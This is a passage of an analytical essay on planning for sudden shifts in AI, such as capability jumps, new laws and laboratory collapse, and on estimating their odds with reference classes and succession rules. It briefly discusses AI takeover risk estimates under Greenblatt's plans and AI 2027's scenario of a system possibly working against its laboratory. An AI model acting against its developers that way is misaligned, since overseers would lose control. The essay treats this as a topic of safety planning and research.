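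Average scores over many tasks have also been fairly predictable. Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power needed to train it. David Owen's extrapolations over a tenfold increase in computing power were less accurate, with errors of up to 20 points, so a forecast of 60% could mean an actual score anywhere from 40% to 80%.

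Scores on single tasks are less predictable. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. In the two they describe, the new model had used roughly ten times as much computing power or more. Some apparent jumps result from how the task is scored. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability p²⁰. As p rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, the share of problems solved goes from 1% to 12% to 82%. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is only partly reassuring, because people usually care about solved problems and may think of a smoother measure, such as accuracy per step, only after the jump.

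The mathematics results of October 2026 are a hard case for the assumption. OpenAI's model was far from reliable, fully solving about 234 of roughly 4,000 open problems, or 6%. Shah and colleagues argue that the most serious harms require reliability, because causing them involves carrying out complex plans. However, reliability matters less when someone can easily check each attempt. Someone trying to break into a computer system needs only one attempt to work, just as a mathematician needs only one correct proof. Outsiders also can't tell whether the model was a jump relative to its inputs unless they know how much computing power and research went into it.

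If the assumption fails, the laboratory could face a much stronger system with safeguards it has tested only on weaker ones. Shah and colleagues say that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to replacing all human work, they would very likely have missed some major problem. They think emergency efforts could deal with some surprises but would be too expensive to rely on. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger thezvi strongly agrees with three of the plan's other assumptions but calls this one "scary as all hell".

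The plan also assumes that developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way. If that approach stops producing progress, much of the safety research will become irrelevant, but so will much of the danger. If a different approach replaces it, the laboratory would have to rethink many of the plans from the start. A smaller shift could come from outside the laboratory if someone found a cheap technique that makes released models much more capable. Every user would then have access to capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

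### AI 2027 and its tabletop exercises

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the AI Futures Project's best-known story, presents one large shift as a fork. A fictional American laboratory has to decide whether to keep using a system that may be working against it, and the story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues added the slowdown ending later because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, so the fork doesn't mean that the two endings are equally likely.

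Kokotajlo and colleagues compare writing a scenario about superhuman AI to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. They concede that superhuman AI would be an even larger departure from past cases than a third world war. They still think a detailed scenario is worth writing, because it raises questions they had missed and lets others judge years later who was right. In August 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a rougher scenario that included sweeping export controls on AI chips, and the US government imposed such controls 14 months later. That scenario also got many things wrong, so one correct prediction is weak evidence for the method, but it shows that a step-by-step story can include a legal change that a trend line would miss.

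The AI Futures Project also runs a four-hour tabletop exercise in which 8 to 14 people play the companies, governments and other actors. According to the project's *About Us* page, the exercise begins in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it considers this the last moment when its story is anywhere close to a robust prediction. It thinks a major government intervention is unlikely before then and expects governments to consider extreme moves afterwards.

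In more than 30 runs of the game, there were always cyberattacks, sometimes an invasion of Taiwan, and in a few cases a world war. The games are useful for finding sequences of events that nobody had considered, but the frequency of an event in them is not its probability. If players invaded Taiwan in 6 of 30 games, that would not mean the chance of an invasion is 20%, because every game started from the same position and many of the players work on AI. None of the games could include a sudden law in 2026, because they all start after it.

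### Plans that depend on political will

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its second long scenario, *AI 2040*, this time as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor reported that the plan calls for a temporary joint pause in frontier research and that accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, had already criticised it.

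*AI 2040* advocates the regime shift it describes, a negotiated deal. Someone who can help negotiate the deal mainly needs to know how it would work and what would happen without it, but a company that can only adapt to the deal needs to know how likely it is, which it can't learn from a story. Kokotajlo has estimated how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan and has already revised that estimate, according to Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*.

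A safety team could prepare for several levels of political support. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out a plan for each level, and adds a Plan E for when almost nobody tries to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety researchers have to work with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | About 10 years of slow, controlled progress |
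| B | The US government | A lead of 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its own lead of 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the company's computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Very little, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If campaigners could move 10 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A, they would lower the overall risk by 0.1 × (75 − 7) = 6.8 percentage points. These estimates are one researcher's judgement, but if they were right, the risk would depend heavily on politics.

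Greenblatt nevertheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. A simple example shows how this can make sense. Suppose there is a 10% chance of enough political will for Plan A and a 50% chance of ending up in Plan D, and a year's research would cut the takeover risk by 4 percentage points in the world it was designed for. Research for Plan A would then lower the overall risk by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points, and research for Plan D by 0.5 × 4 = 2 points. The result would reverse if research could cut the risk more than five times as much under Plan A as under Plan D.

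In this scheme, a sudden law moves everyone from one plan to another. A team that had prepared only for Plan D might then have two extra years and not know how to use them, so it would help to keep a short list of work that becomes possible only with more time.

### Testing a policy against a scenario

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends using detailed stories to test proposals. Scenario planning explores many possible futures, while scenario scrutiny looks for weaknesses in one plan:

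1. Write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better.
2. After each event, ask what happens next.
3. Ask whether each actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If not, explain why.
4. Change an assumption, for example by giving China time to build its own chip industry, and see whether the policy still works.

If nobody can write such a story, the policy is in serious trouble. If someone can, it has passed only a minimum test.

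Retraining workers has helped in earlier waves of automation, but in a story about AI that can do all office work, the writer has to say which jobs the retrained people will take and how soon machines will be able to do those too. The project also caught a mistake in its own plan. The plan called for the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but much of the technology for verifying such an agreement did not exist. The project added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

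The method can also show how one shift leads to another. Suppose someone proposes that the government halt all frontier training for six months after a serious accident. In the story, which uses invented numbers, a laboratory has $10 billion in cash, earns $3 billion a month and spends $5 billion a month, mostly on data centres it has already leased. The halt barely reduces its costs, and investors won't put in more money until they know when training can resume. The laboratory runs out of cash after 10 ÷ (5 − 3) = 5 months, one month before the halt ends. The proposal therefore needs a plan for a laboratory going bankrupt, which its supporters might never have considered.

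One reader of the project's post objected that step 3 fails when leaders act on impulse, citing tariffs and incoherent export controls. The US government's quick reversal on the H20 chip supports this objection, because a writer who assumed the government had a stable interest would have struggled to fit both the restriction and the reversal into one story.

The project acknowledges other drawbacks of using stories. A story cannot easily express probabilities, as in "then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalises AGI". Readers can't tell which details matter, and writers may become attached to a single future, so the project recommends writing several stories. The case for scenario scrutiny still rests mostly on examples, which don't show that policies that pass the test work better in practice.

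### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues also want planners to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than to optimise for one date. Their comparison of AGI planning with planning for a war over Taiwan is a good argument for preparing, but military planners also specify which command responds and with what forces. A government planning for AGI would first have to decide who is in charge.

AI strategists divide policies by how much their value depends on when transformative AI arrives. Some policies are worthwhile whether it arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. These include building technical expertise in government, developing the capacity to evaluate AI systems and track their progress, and creating forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on some timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if transformative AI will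 arrive soon, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it will arrive late.

The charity from the earlier examples would benefit in almost any future from testing a second AI supplier and keeping its data in a portable form. The value of a five-year lease on offices for 50 researchers depends on when AI systems start doing most of the research. If that happens after two years, the charity loses money on the lease.

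Even the first group depends partly on timing. An evaluation centre that takes three years to become useful won't help if AGI arrives in two. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and favour actions they can carry out quickly. They also warn against using the threat of catastrophe to justify any amount of precaution. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on a present one, and early rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply.

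AI strategists' advice on when to act varies by subject. They recommend basing security measures on what AI systems can demonstrably do, and taking those measures before the public can use the systems. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. Help for workers can wait until job losses are measurable, but governments need years to build the systems that deliver it, so they have to start building them well before then. Sarma and colleagues are wary of trip wires that would set off such responses automatically.

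Others have tried to agree on actions without first agreeing on a forecast. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop in July 2026 for 46 leaders from AI laboratories, trade unions, civil society and international organisations. The participants started with two very different futures and worked backwards to find actions worth taking that year in either case. The results depend on which futures are chosen, since an action that suits both may still fail in a third.

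### Government scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the paper in February 2026, with input from the writing team of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment for governments.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | About as capable as in late 2025 |
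| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Able to do many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Equal to people or better at cognitive tasks |

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to their four scenarios, and judged that the evidence up to October 2025 could not rule out any of them. The mathematics results of October 2026 rule out the scenario in which capabilities stayed at their late-2025 level. A planner who still gave all four equal attention would be wasting a quarter of it.

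*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, presents five scenarios meant as a shared baseline for all departments. They combine six uncertainties, including capability, security, job losses and global cooperation. For its first set, in 2023, the office used five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. This is a good way to test plans against different conditions, but the number of scenarios with a given feature doesn't indicate how likely that feature is.

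The office gives no likelihoods for its scenarios and assumes that the British government does not intervene. A department can then add its own policy to each scenario and see what changes, much as Congress can measure a new law against the CBO's baseline. But a British company can't use the scenarios to find out whether a new law will restrict its product.

The scenarios are also becoming outdated. The low end of their capability scale for 2030 is AI that supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results less than four months after the office published this in June 2026. The two scenarios with the lowest capability need revising, although breakthroughs in mathematics don't guarantee breakthroughs in biology.

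Other institutes have also published scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios because they are increasingly plausible, there may be little time left, and the danger is great. This reasoning includes a rough judgement of probability, although it doesn't give a number.

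### Which shifts get less attention

These works focus far more on capability than on law or company finances. Capability defines all four OECD scenarios and separates the three main paths in the British set. Google DeepMind's core assumptions about how AGI will be developed also concern the technology. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching five kinds of indicator, of which three track what AI systems can do, one tracks investment in computing power, and one tracks economic effects. None would help a planner foresee an emergency bill or a laboratory's failure to pay its debts.

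AI strategists mostly treat regulation as a policy choice. The AI Futures Project recommends it, Greenblatt sorts plans by how much regulation is politically possible, and the Government Office for Science leaves out British intervention so that departments can add their own. All three write largely for people who make policy or hope to influence it. Their work is less useful to a business surprised by a new rule, as Nvidia was by the H20 order. One reader of the *AI 2040* announcement noticed that the plan leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies, although the government has the legal powers and strong political motives for one.

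The collapse of a laboratory gets the least attention, though the British scenarios come closest to covering it. In "Slow Burn", a market correction in 2028 destroys many start-ups and laboratories cut back on safety research, but large technology companies survive and Britain avoids a recession. In "Open Frontier", customers move to cheaper models whose weights anyone can download, so the leading developers lose value, which sets off a wider correction. Both scenarios deal mainly with markets and growth, and don't help a customer whose supplier is about to switch off its service, as Character.AI warned it would do if nobody made a suitable bid.

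A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive can reasonably leave out the collapse of a single laboratory. If it is one of several similar laboratories, its competitors can hire its staff and lease its data centres, so the total effort may hardly fall. The exception is a cause that affects all the laboratories, such as investors losing confidence in them all at once. Nobody is then left to hire the staff and lease the data centres, and progress could slow everywhere.

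This comparison covers only works about the future of AI. Planners can get good information about new bills from lawyers and about company debts from credit analysts. But someone still has to combine this information with the capability scenarios, because a jump in capabilities could prompt a sudden law, which could bankrupt a laboratory.

### Companies, intelligence agencies and AI strategists compared

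The table describes common practice, and each group has exceptions.

| | Companies | Intelligence agencies | AI strategists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the main forecast assumes | Business continues roughly as before | The analysts' most likely reading of events, which often means that the present order survives | Capability keeps rising with computing power and research effort, often with no deliberate slowdown |
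| Where shifts go | Scenarios, stress tests and reverse stress tests | Alternatives beside the main judgement, or separate papers on unlikely events | Forks in a story, sets of scenarios, or a plan for each level of political will |
| Whether shifts carry numbers | Often for the size of the loss, less often for its likelihood | Probability ranges for main judgements, often none for separate papers | Often for arrival dates, rarely for scenarios |
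| Who must act | Managers and boards, sometimes under orders from a regulator | Officials outside the agency | Laboratories and governments, most of which did not ask for the advice |
| How the work is checked | Financial results and, for banks, a regulator's models | Post-mortems, mostly after surprises | Public criticism and a few forecasts that have come due |

Part of the difference comes from the time horizon. Shell's managers had to decide on plants that took years to build and more years to pay off, so they could work out what a wrong assumption would cost and when. An intelligence analyst usually looks ahead a few months or years and can revise an estimate next month. Many AI strategists write about the period to 2030. This gives a government little time to set up a new agency, but it is a long period to forecast because advances in AI can overtake part of a scenario within four months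 of publication.

AI strategists differ even more in the feedback they get. A company sees its results every year, and an agency at least learns whether a government fell. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. Strategists have to check intermediate steps, as the AI Futures Project did with its figures for 2025, or invite criticism. The project has offered $100 for finding an error in *AI 2027*, at least $250 for changing its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for writing a high-quality alternative scenario. Such criticism can reveal weak arguments, but not which future will happen.

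AI forecasts can also affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting an early date for AGI may attract money and talent, which brings AGI closer, or alarm regulators, who may delay it. Shell's private scenarios had no such effect on the oil embargo. It can therefore be hard to tell whether an AI forecast that turned out wrong was a bad forecast or a successful warning.

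The groups also differ in who bears the loss. If a bank holds too little capital, its shareholders lose first, but depositors and taxpayers may lose too, which is a good reason for a regulator to choose the disaster in a stress test. A laboratory that is wrong about continuity would also suffer, but most of the harm could fall on people who had no say in its plan. Google DeepMind chose the continuity assumption in its plan and judged the evidence for it itself. In an equivalent of the bank stress test, an outside body would specify a jump in capability and require each laboratory to show how its safeguards would cope.

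Someone planning for a single organisation can borrow capability scenarios from the OECD or the British government. But they will have to write their own scenario for the collapse of the organisation's supplier or funder, because nobody else would lose enough from that collapse to write one.

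## Putting a number on a shift no model covers

If the charity has to set its reserve this month, it may need a probability for its supplier's collapse, even without a model of one. Forecasters usually start from a count of similar past cases and correct it by judgement:

1. Define the event, with a deadline, so that a stranger could check whether it happened.
2. Find at least two reference classes and write down how each differs from the case at hand.
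3. Convert each count into a yearly rate, then into a chance over the planning period.
4. Adjust for what is different now, giving a reason for each change.
5. Reserve a catch-all for shifts nobody has listed.
6. State a range by redoing the sum with the lowest and highest inputs you could defend.

For the third step, suppose a share F of the cases had the event within n years. The yearly rate is then r = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n), and the chance of the event within t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t.

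Defining the shift is harder than it looks, because nobody can score a forecast of "a sudden leap in AI". Single tests of AI quickly stop being useful as models reach the top score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many tests into one scale, which can also detect rapid accelerations. The charity could use that scale to define a jump it can check: "Before the end of 2029, a model is released that scores at least a year ahead of the previous two years' trend on the combined scale."

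For the second step, *Base Rates and Reference Classes* advises forecasters to use the simplest reference class they can find, or to average over many ways of building one so that no single choice decides the answer.

### An event that has never happened

Suppose that for four years a regulator has had the power to suspend AI services and has never used it. The charity wants to know how likely the regulator is to use it in the next three years. Four years without a suspension can't justify a forecast of 0%.

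The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases in the 18th century. It assumes that, before any data come in, every possible yearly chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A starting assumption of this kind is a prior. After n years without the event, the rule puts next year's chance at 1/(n + 2), which is 1/6 after four years, 1/7 after five and 1/8 after six. The chance of three more quiet years is

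5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 62.5%

so the chance of a suspension is 37.5%.

The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to yearly chances close to 0% or 100%. Next year's chance becomes 0.5/(n + 1), and the chance of three quiet years is 9/10 × 11/12 × 13/14 = 77%. The forecast drops to 23% although the evidence is the same. A comment on *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* explains the motive for this prior. If you treat all probabilities as equally likely, you don't treat all odds as equally likely, and the choice between the two scales is arbitrary. The statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted a prior that did not depend on that choice.

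Laplace's rule also depends on how you divide time. With 48 quiet months instead of four quiet years, it gives 42%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, remove this problem by treating time as continuous. If an event has happened S times in T years, the chance that it does not happen in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

If the planner began the observation period at the first known event, the exponent is −S, because that event was bound to be in the sample. For the regulator, the formula gives a 43% chance of a suspension. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives too high a probability when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is short, as is the case for most regime shifts.

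All these rules also imply that the event will happen eventually. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2024) discusses the biologist's alternative, which allows for the possibility that it never will. Suppose the charity starts with a 50% chance that the regulator would never use its power, and applies Laplace's rule to the other 50%. After four years in which the regulator doesn't use it, the chance that it never will rises to 83%, and the chance that it will in the next three years falls to about 6%.

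The prior matters so much because four years without a shift rule out very little. The probability of four such years is 6% if the yearly chance of a shift is 50%, 92% if it is 1 in 50, and 99% if it is 1 in 300. The record is strong evidence against a yearly chance of 50%, but it can't distinguish 1 in 50 from 1 in 300.

Tom Davidson found the same problem when estimating the chance of AGI by 2036 from the fact that nobody had built it between 1956 and 2020. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, points out that Laplace's rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the very first year of research, and so gives 20% by 2036. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives 4%. Davidson's version replaces the 2 in Laplace's formula with a number X, so that the first-year chance is 1/X and the chance after n quiet years is 1/(X + n). Applied to the regulator, it gives these results:

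| Chance in the first year | Three-year chance before any data | Three-year chance after four quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 75% | 37.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 25% | 19% |
| 1 in 50 | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the lower rows, the answer depends almost entirely on the planner's starting belief. Davidson therefore chose the first-year chance from reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious field of science is trying to build, and arrived at a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Planners who use Laplace's rule because it seems neutral are making a strong and usually implausible assumption.

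### Jumps in capability

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), from the research group AI Impacts, is the largest count of technological jumps. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph, clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous pace. About 32% of the trends had at least one such jump, and jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year.

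This rate is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts mostly looked at cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports far more jumps under a looser definition, with 20 of the 38 trends having one worth at least ten years of progress. The two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere judged that twelve had shown a big jump, and perhaps four would have met AI Impacts' stricter standard. The rate again came to about 0.1% a year. Sempere then raised the estimate for AI, giving a 30% chance that the technology is prone to big jumps and, if it is, a 2% chance of one each year. Sempere admitted that this adjustment was not made "in a principled way".

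Defining a jump as a century of progress works better for pyramids than for AI, which progresses much faster. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions a recent doubling time of about four months for the length of coding task that AI systems can complete. At that pace, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, which would take a system from one-hour tasks to tasks of more than 100,000 years. A jump of two years' progress would ruin most plans but wouldn't appear in AI Impacts' count.

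Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closer to what a planner needs. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of AI capability when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pattern that best fit the data was a single jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. Those three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. The fourth showed no acceleration. If we count this as one break in about four years of data, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 1 − (1 + 3/4)^−2 = 67% chance of another within three years.

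| What the planner counts | Rate | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Century-sized jumps, by year (Grace) | 0.1% a year | 0.3% |
| Century-sized jumps, with Sempere's adjustment for AI | 30% × 2% a year | 1.8% |
| Century-sized jumps, by new record (Grace) | 1.4% per record | 19% |
| Breaks in the trend of AI capability (Epoch AI) | 1 in about four years | 67% |

The third row assumes that AI sets five records a year on the chosen measure. The unit of counting matters even when the definition stays the same, because at that rate AI would set more records in three years than shipbuilding did in a century. But AI's frequent records are small steps, so 1.4% per record is probably too high.

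The last row best fits the charity's definition, a year ahead of trend, although it is based on one event that analysts went looking for. I would not go below 20% or above 70%. No formula supplies those bounds, so a forecaster has to judge them.

Narrow definitions also produce more jumps than broad ones, since single abilities are less predictable than average scores. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Commenters on Sempere's post disagreed about whether the language model GPT-3 was a jump. It had ten times as many parameters as the largest model before it, but its accuracy in predicting text followed the existing trend. Another commenter thought the useful question was whether a change came too fast for the people who had to respond to it.

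In Grace's data, 15 trends had sharp changes in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one of those changes coincided with a jump. A planner who sees a jump should therefore expect faster progress afterwards, as happened with reasoning models, rather than a return to the old growth rate from a higher level.

### The collapse of a laboratory

Heavily funded start-ups are the obvious reference class for AI laboratories. Fortune's *What percent of unicorns fail* (2021) reports the investor Ali Tamaseb's count of companies founded between 2005 and 2018 that had reached a value of $1 billion. By 2021, 16.9% of them had closed or fallen below that value. Some had been worth a billion for a decade and others for only a few years. If the average was five years, the rate is 3.6% a year, or 10.5% over three years.

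SaaStr's *Where are the 2021 unicorns today?* uses data from Carta, a company that manages share records for start-ups. Of the companies worth at least $1 billion in 2021, only 14, or 2.3%, had shut down. If those shutdowns happened over three to four years, the chance of such a company shutting down within three years is about 2%. Another 10.9% had raised money at a lower valuation, and about 60% had neither raised money nor been sold, so their current value was unknown.

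The estimates differ by a factor of five because they measure different events. Tamaseb counts a company as a failure if its value drops from $2 billion to $900 million, but its customers may notice nothing. The charity needs to know whether its supplier will stop serving it, so it should start near 2%. A foundation whose endowment consists of the laboratory's shares should start nearer 10%.

Both classes fit a company like Character.AI fairly well, but they fit a leading laboratory less well. Such a laboratory needs far more outside money than a typical start-up, which raises the risk, but its large backers have a reason to rescue it, which lowers the chance that its service stops. The charity might widen the 2% estimate to a range of 1–6% and record both reasons.

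Failures also cluster in bad years. After the funding boom of 2021, the business school Chicago Booth warned that investors' reluctance to pay high valuations would cause significant down rounds or failures. Suppose a supplier's risk of failing is 0.5% in four normal years out of five and 8% in the fifth, which averages 2% a year. If two such suppliers failed independently, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 0.02², or 0.04%. If they share the same bad years, it is 0.8 × 0.005² + 0.2 × 0.08² = 0.13%, about three times as high. A charity that counts on switching to a second supplier should use the larger figure.

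### Sudden regulation

There is no standard count of sudden technology laws, so the planner has to build a class from rules that share the same author, target and legal power. US limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China are a good example. In April 2024 a planner knew of two, from October 2022 and October 2023. With the clock starting at the first, 18 months earlier, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives

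1 − (1 + 1/1.5)^−2 = 64%

for another within a year. The H20 order came 12 months later. One hit proves little, and two cases are a thin basis for any rate, but the estimate would have been enough to stop Nvidia's customers from treating a third rule as remote.

That class doesn't help forecast an order to halt the training of large models, which has no precedent. Aircraft groundings work by the same mechanism, in which an emergency order stops a technology after an accident. Between 1979 and 2025 the US aviation regulator grounded at least four types of large jet: the DC-10, the Boeing 787, the 737 MAX and the MD-11. The same formula gives about a 22% chance of another such grounding within three years.

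But the aviation regulator already had the power to act, and in each case it could cite a crash or a fire. If the charity thinks there is a one in four chance that an agency will hold a similar power over AI training for most of the next three years, the estimate falls to between 5% and 6%. That estimate now depends mostly on the one in four figure, which is a political guess. The reference class still has some value because it splits one vague question into two, and a lawyer could help answer one of them.

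### When the argument itself is wrong

Every estimate so far assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add a term for the chance that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

X is the event and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a model of the supplier's finances gives a 1% chance of collapse. The charity trusts the model at 80% and thinks the chance would be 20% if the model is wrong. The total is

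0.01 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% + 4% = 4.8%

Five-sixths of this total comes from the part nobody modelled. If an analyst spends a month refining the model and its estimate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the total falls only to 4.4%. The charity would learn more by asking what could make the model wrong.

Ord and colleagues developed the correction for tiny risks of enormous disasters. One of their cases is a particle collider in New York, where a safety argument put the chance of a planet-destroying accident below 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far more than the risk being estimated. The collider had run for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety,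 although nobody could have observed its destruction. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so finding a flaw in the argument didn't necessarily mean the collider was dangerous.

An argument can fail in its theory, in the model built from the theory, or in the calculation. The AI Futures Project has described errors of the last two kinds in its own work. Its first model of AI timelines, published with *AI 2027*, left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI systems would speed up that research. By December 2025, changes to the model had moved its median date for full coding automation about three to five years later. The project said these improvements had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

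Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a flaw in a model could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than estimated. But when an estimate is very low, almost any alternative is higher, so allowing for error raises it. For the same reason, allowing for error lowers a very high estimate. With the same 80% trust in the model and fallback estimate of 20%, a model's estimate of 95% becomes 80%.

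The hardest input to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of the event if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone would know what value to use for the collider. For a company's collapse, a planner can at least use a broad reference class. A second argument also makes the total less sensitive to this input. Suppose a credit analyst using different data also arrives at 1%, with the same 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 4% chance that both arguments fail, and the total drops from 4.8% to about 1.8%. This reduction doesn't apply if both analysts rely on the same published accounts.

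### Adjustments by the AI Futures Project

In December 2025, Lifland's settings for the project's new model gave a median of late 2030 for the arrival of the Automated Coder. Lifland published mid-2032 instead, mainly to account for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, which the model left out. The date by which Lifland was 90% confident it would arrive moved further, from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but made both early and late arrival more likely.

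In the August 2026 update, Halstead judged the model too confident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. If Halstead gave the model an 80% chance of being right, Ord and colleagues' formula implies that the probability when the model is wrong is 20% by 2030, since 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60, and about 40% by 2035. Readers can argue with those figures more easily than with a general feeling that the model is overconfident.

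Lifland had one piece of evidence that such adjustments help. Lifland had moved the earlier model's median for a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and by the end of 2025 thought 2030 looked more accurate. But the milestone had not arrived, so this only compared one forecast with a newer one. A later check of the same kind gave evidence against adjusting, because by August 2026 Lifland's median was January 2030, earlier than even the unadjusted date of late 2030. The two forecasts aren't fully comparable, because only the August one explicitly excluded deliberate slowdowns.

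The direction of an adjustment needs its own justification. Unknown errors alone are a reason to widen a forecast on both sides, as Kokotajlo did. Moving the median later requires a reason to think the errors make the forecast too early. Lifland could point to the first model, whose main corrections had all moved the date later. Kokotajlo also wrote of wanting to "err on the side of caution", meaning later dates. But for a team that must have safeguards ready in time, the cautious assumption is an earlier date, so caution isn't a neutral reason to adjust a forecast.

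These adjustments did not all go in one direction. Lifland also raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and production. This omission is specific, so someone could later add the missing automation to the model and test it. Readers can only come to trust an allowance for "unknown mistakes" over many forecasts, if the forecaster records and scores both the model's figure and the adjusted one.

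### Sizing the catch-all

A charity can estimate its catch-all probability from its own history. Suppose eight events in the past ten years forced it to redo its budget, and two of them (25%) were not on any of its risk lists. Laplace's rule, which is reasonable here because unlisted events are neither certain nor absurd, raises that share to (2 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 30%. If the listed shifts have a combined chance of 30% over the next three years, these shares imply roughly another 10–13% for unlisted ones.

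A plan that leaves out the line for unlisted shifts in effect gives them a probability of 0%, though critics doubt that such shifts can have a probability at all. The estimated probability can justify a larger reserve or a shorter lease, but not a particular response, because nobody knows what the shift would be. When an unlisted shift occurs, the charity should add that kind of shift to the list and recalculate the share.

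### Common errors

Adding the chances of separate shifts doesn't give the chance that at least one will happen. Suppose the three-year chances are 20% for a capability jump, 15% for a strict law and 10% for a supplier's collapse. The sum is 45%, but if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 39%. If half of the collapse risk exists only because a law might cause it, the chance is 36%. Planners can avoid the mistake by listing every combination, such as "law and collapse but no jump", and checking that their chances total 100%.

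Double counting is harder to spot. The term for a wrong model and the catch-all both cover things the model left out, so a planner who adds a full allowance for each counts the same ignorance twice. The same happens when someone subtracts another 20% for slowdowns from a forecast that already allows for one. Two reference classes can also share cases. Character.AI would appear both in a count of failed billion-dollar start-ups and in a count of failed AI companies, and averaging the two rates would give it extra weight.

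The decimal in 4.8% is useful for checking the arithmetic but gives no information about the supplier. If the charity could defend any level of trust in its model from 70% to 90%, and any fallback chance from 5% to 40%, the total ranges from 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4% to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 40 = 12.7%. The charity should write "about 5%, and plausibly from 1% to 13%", and list the inputs beside it so that the next person can change them.

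## How accurate such numbers have been

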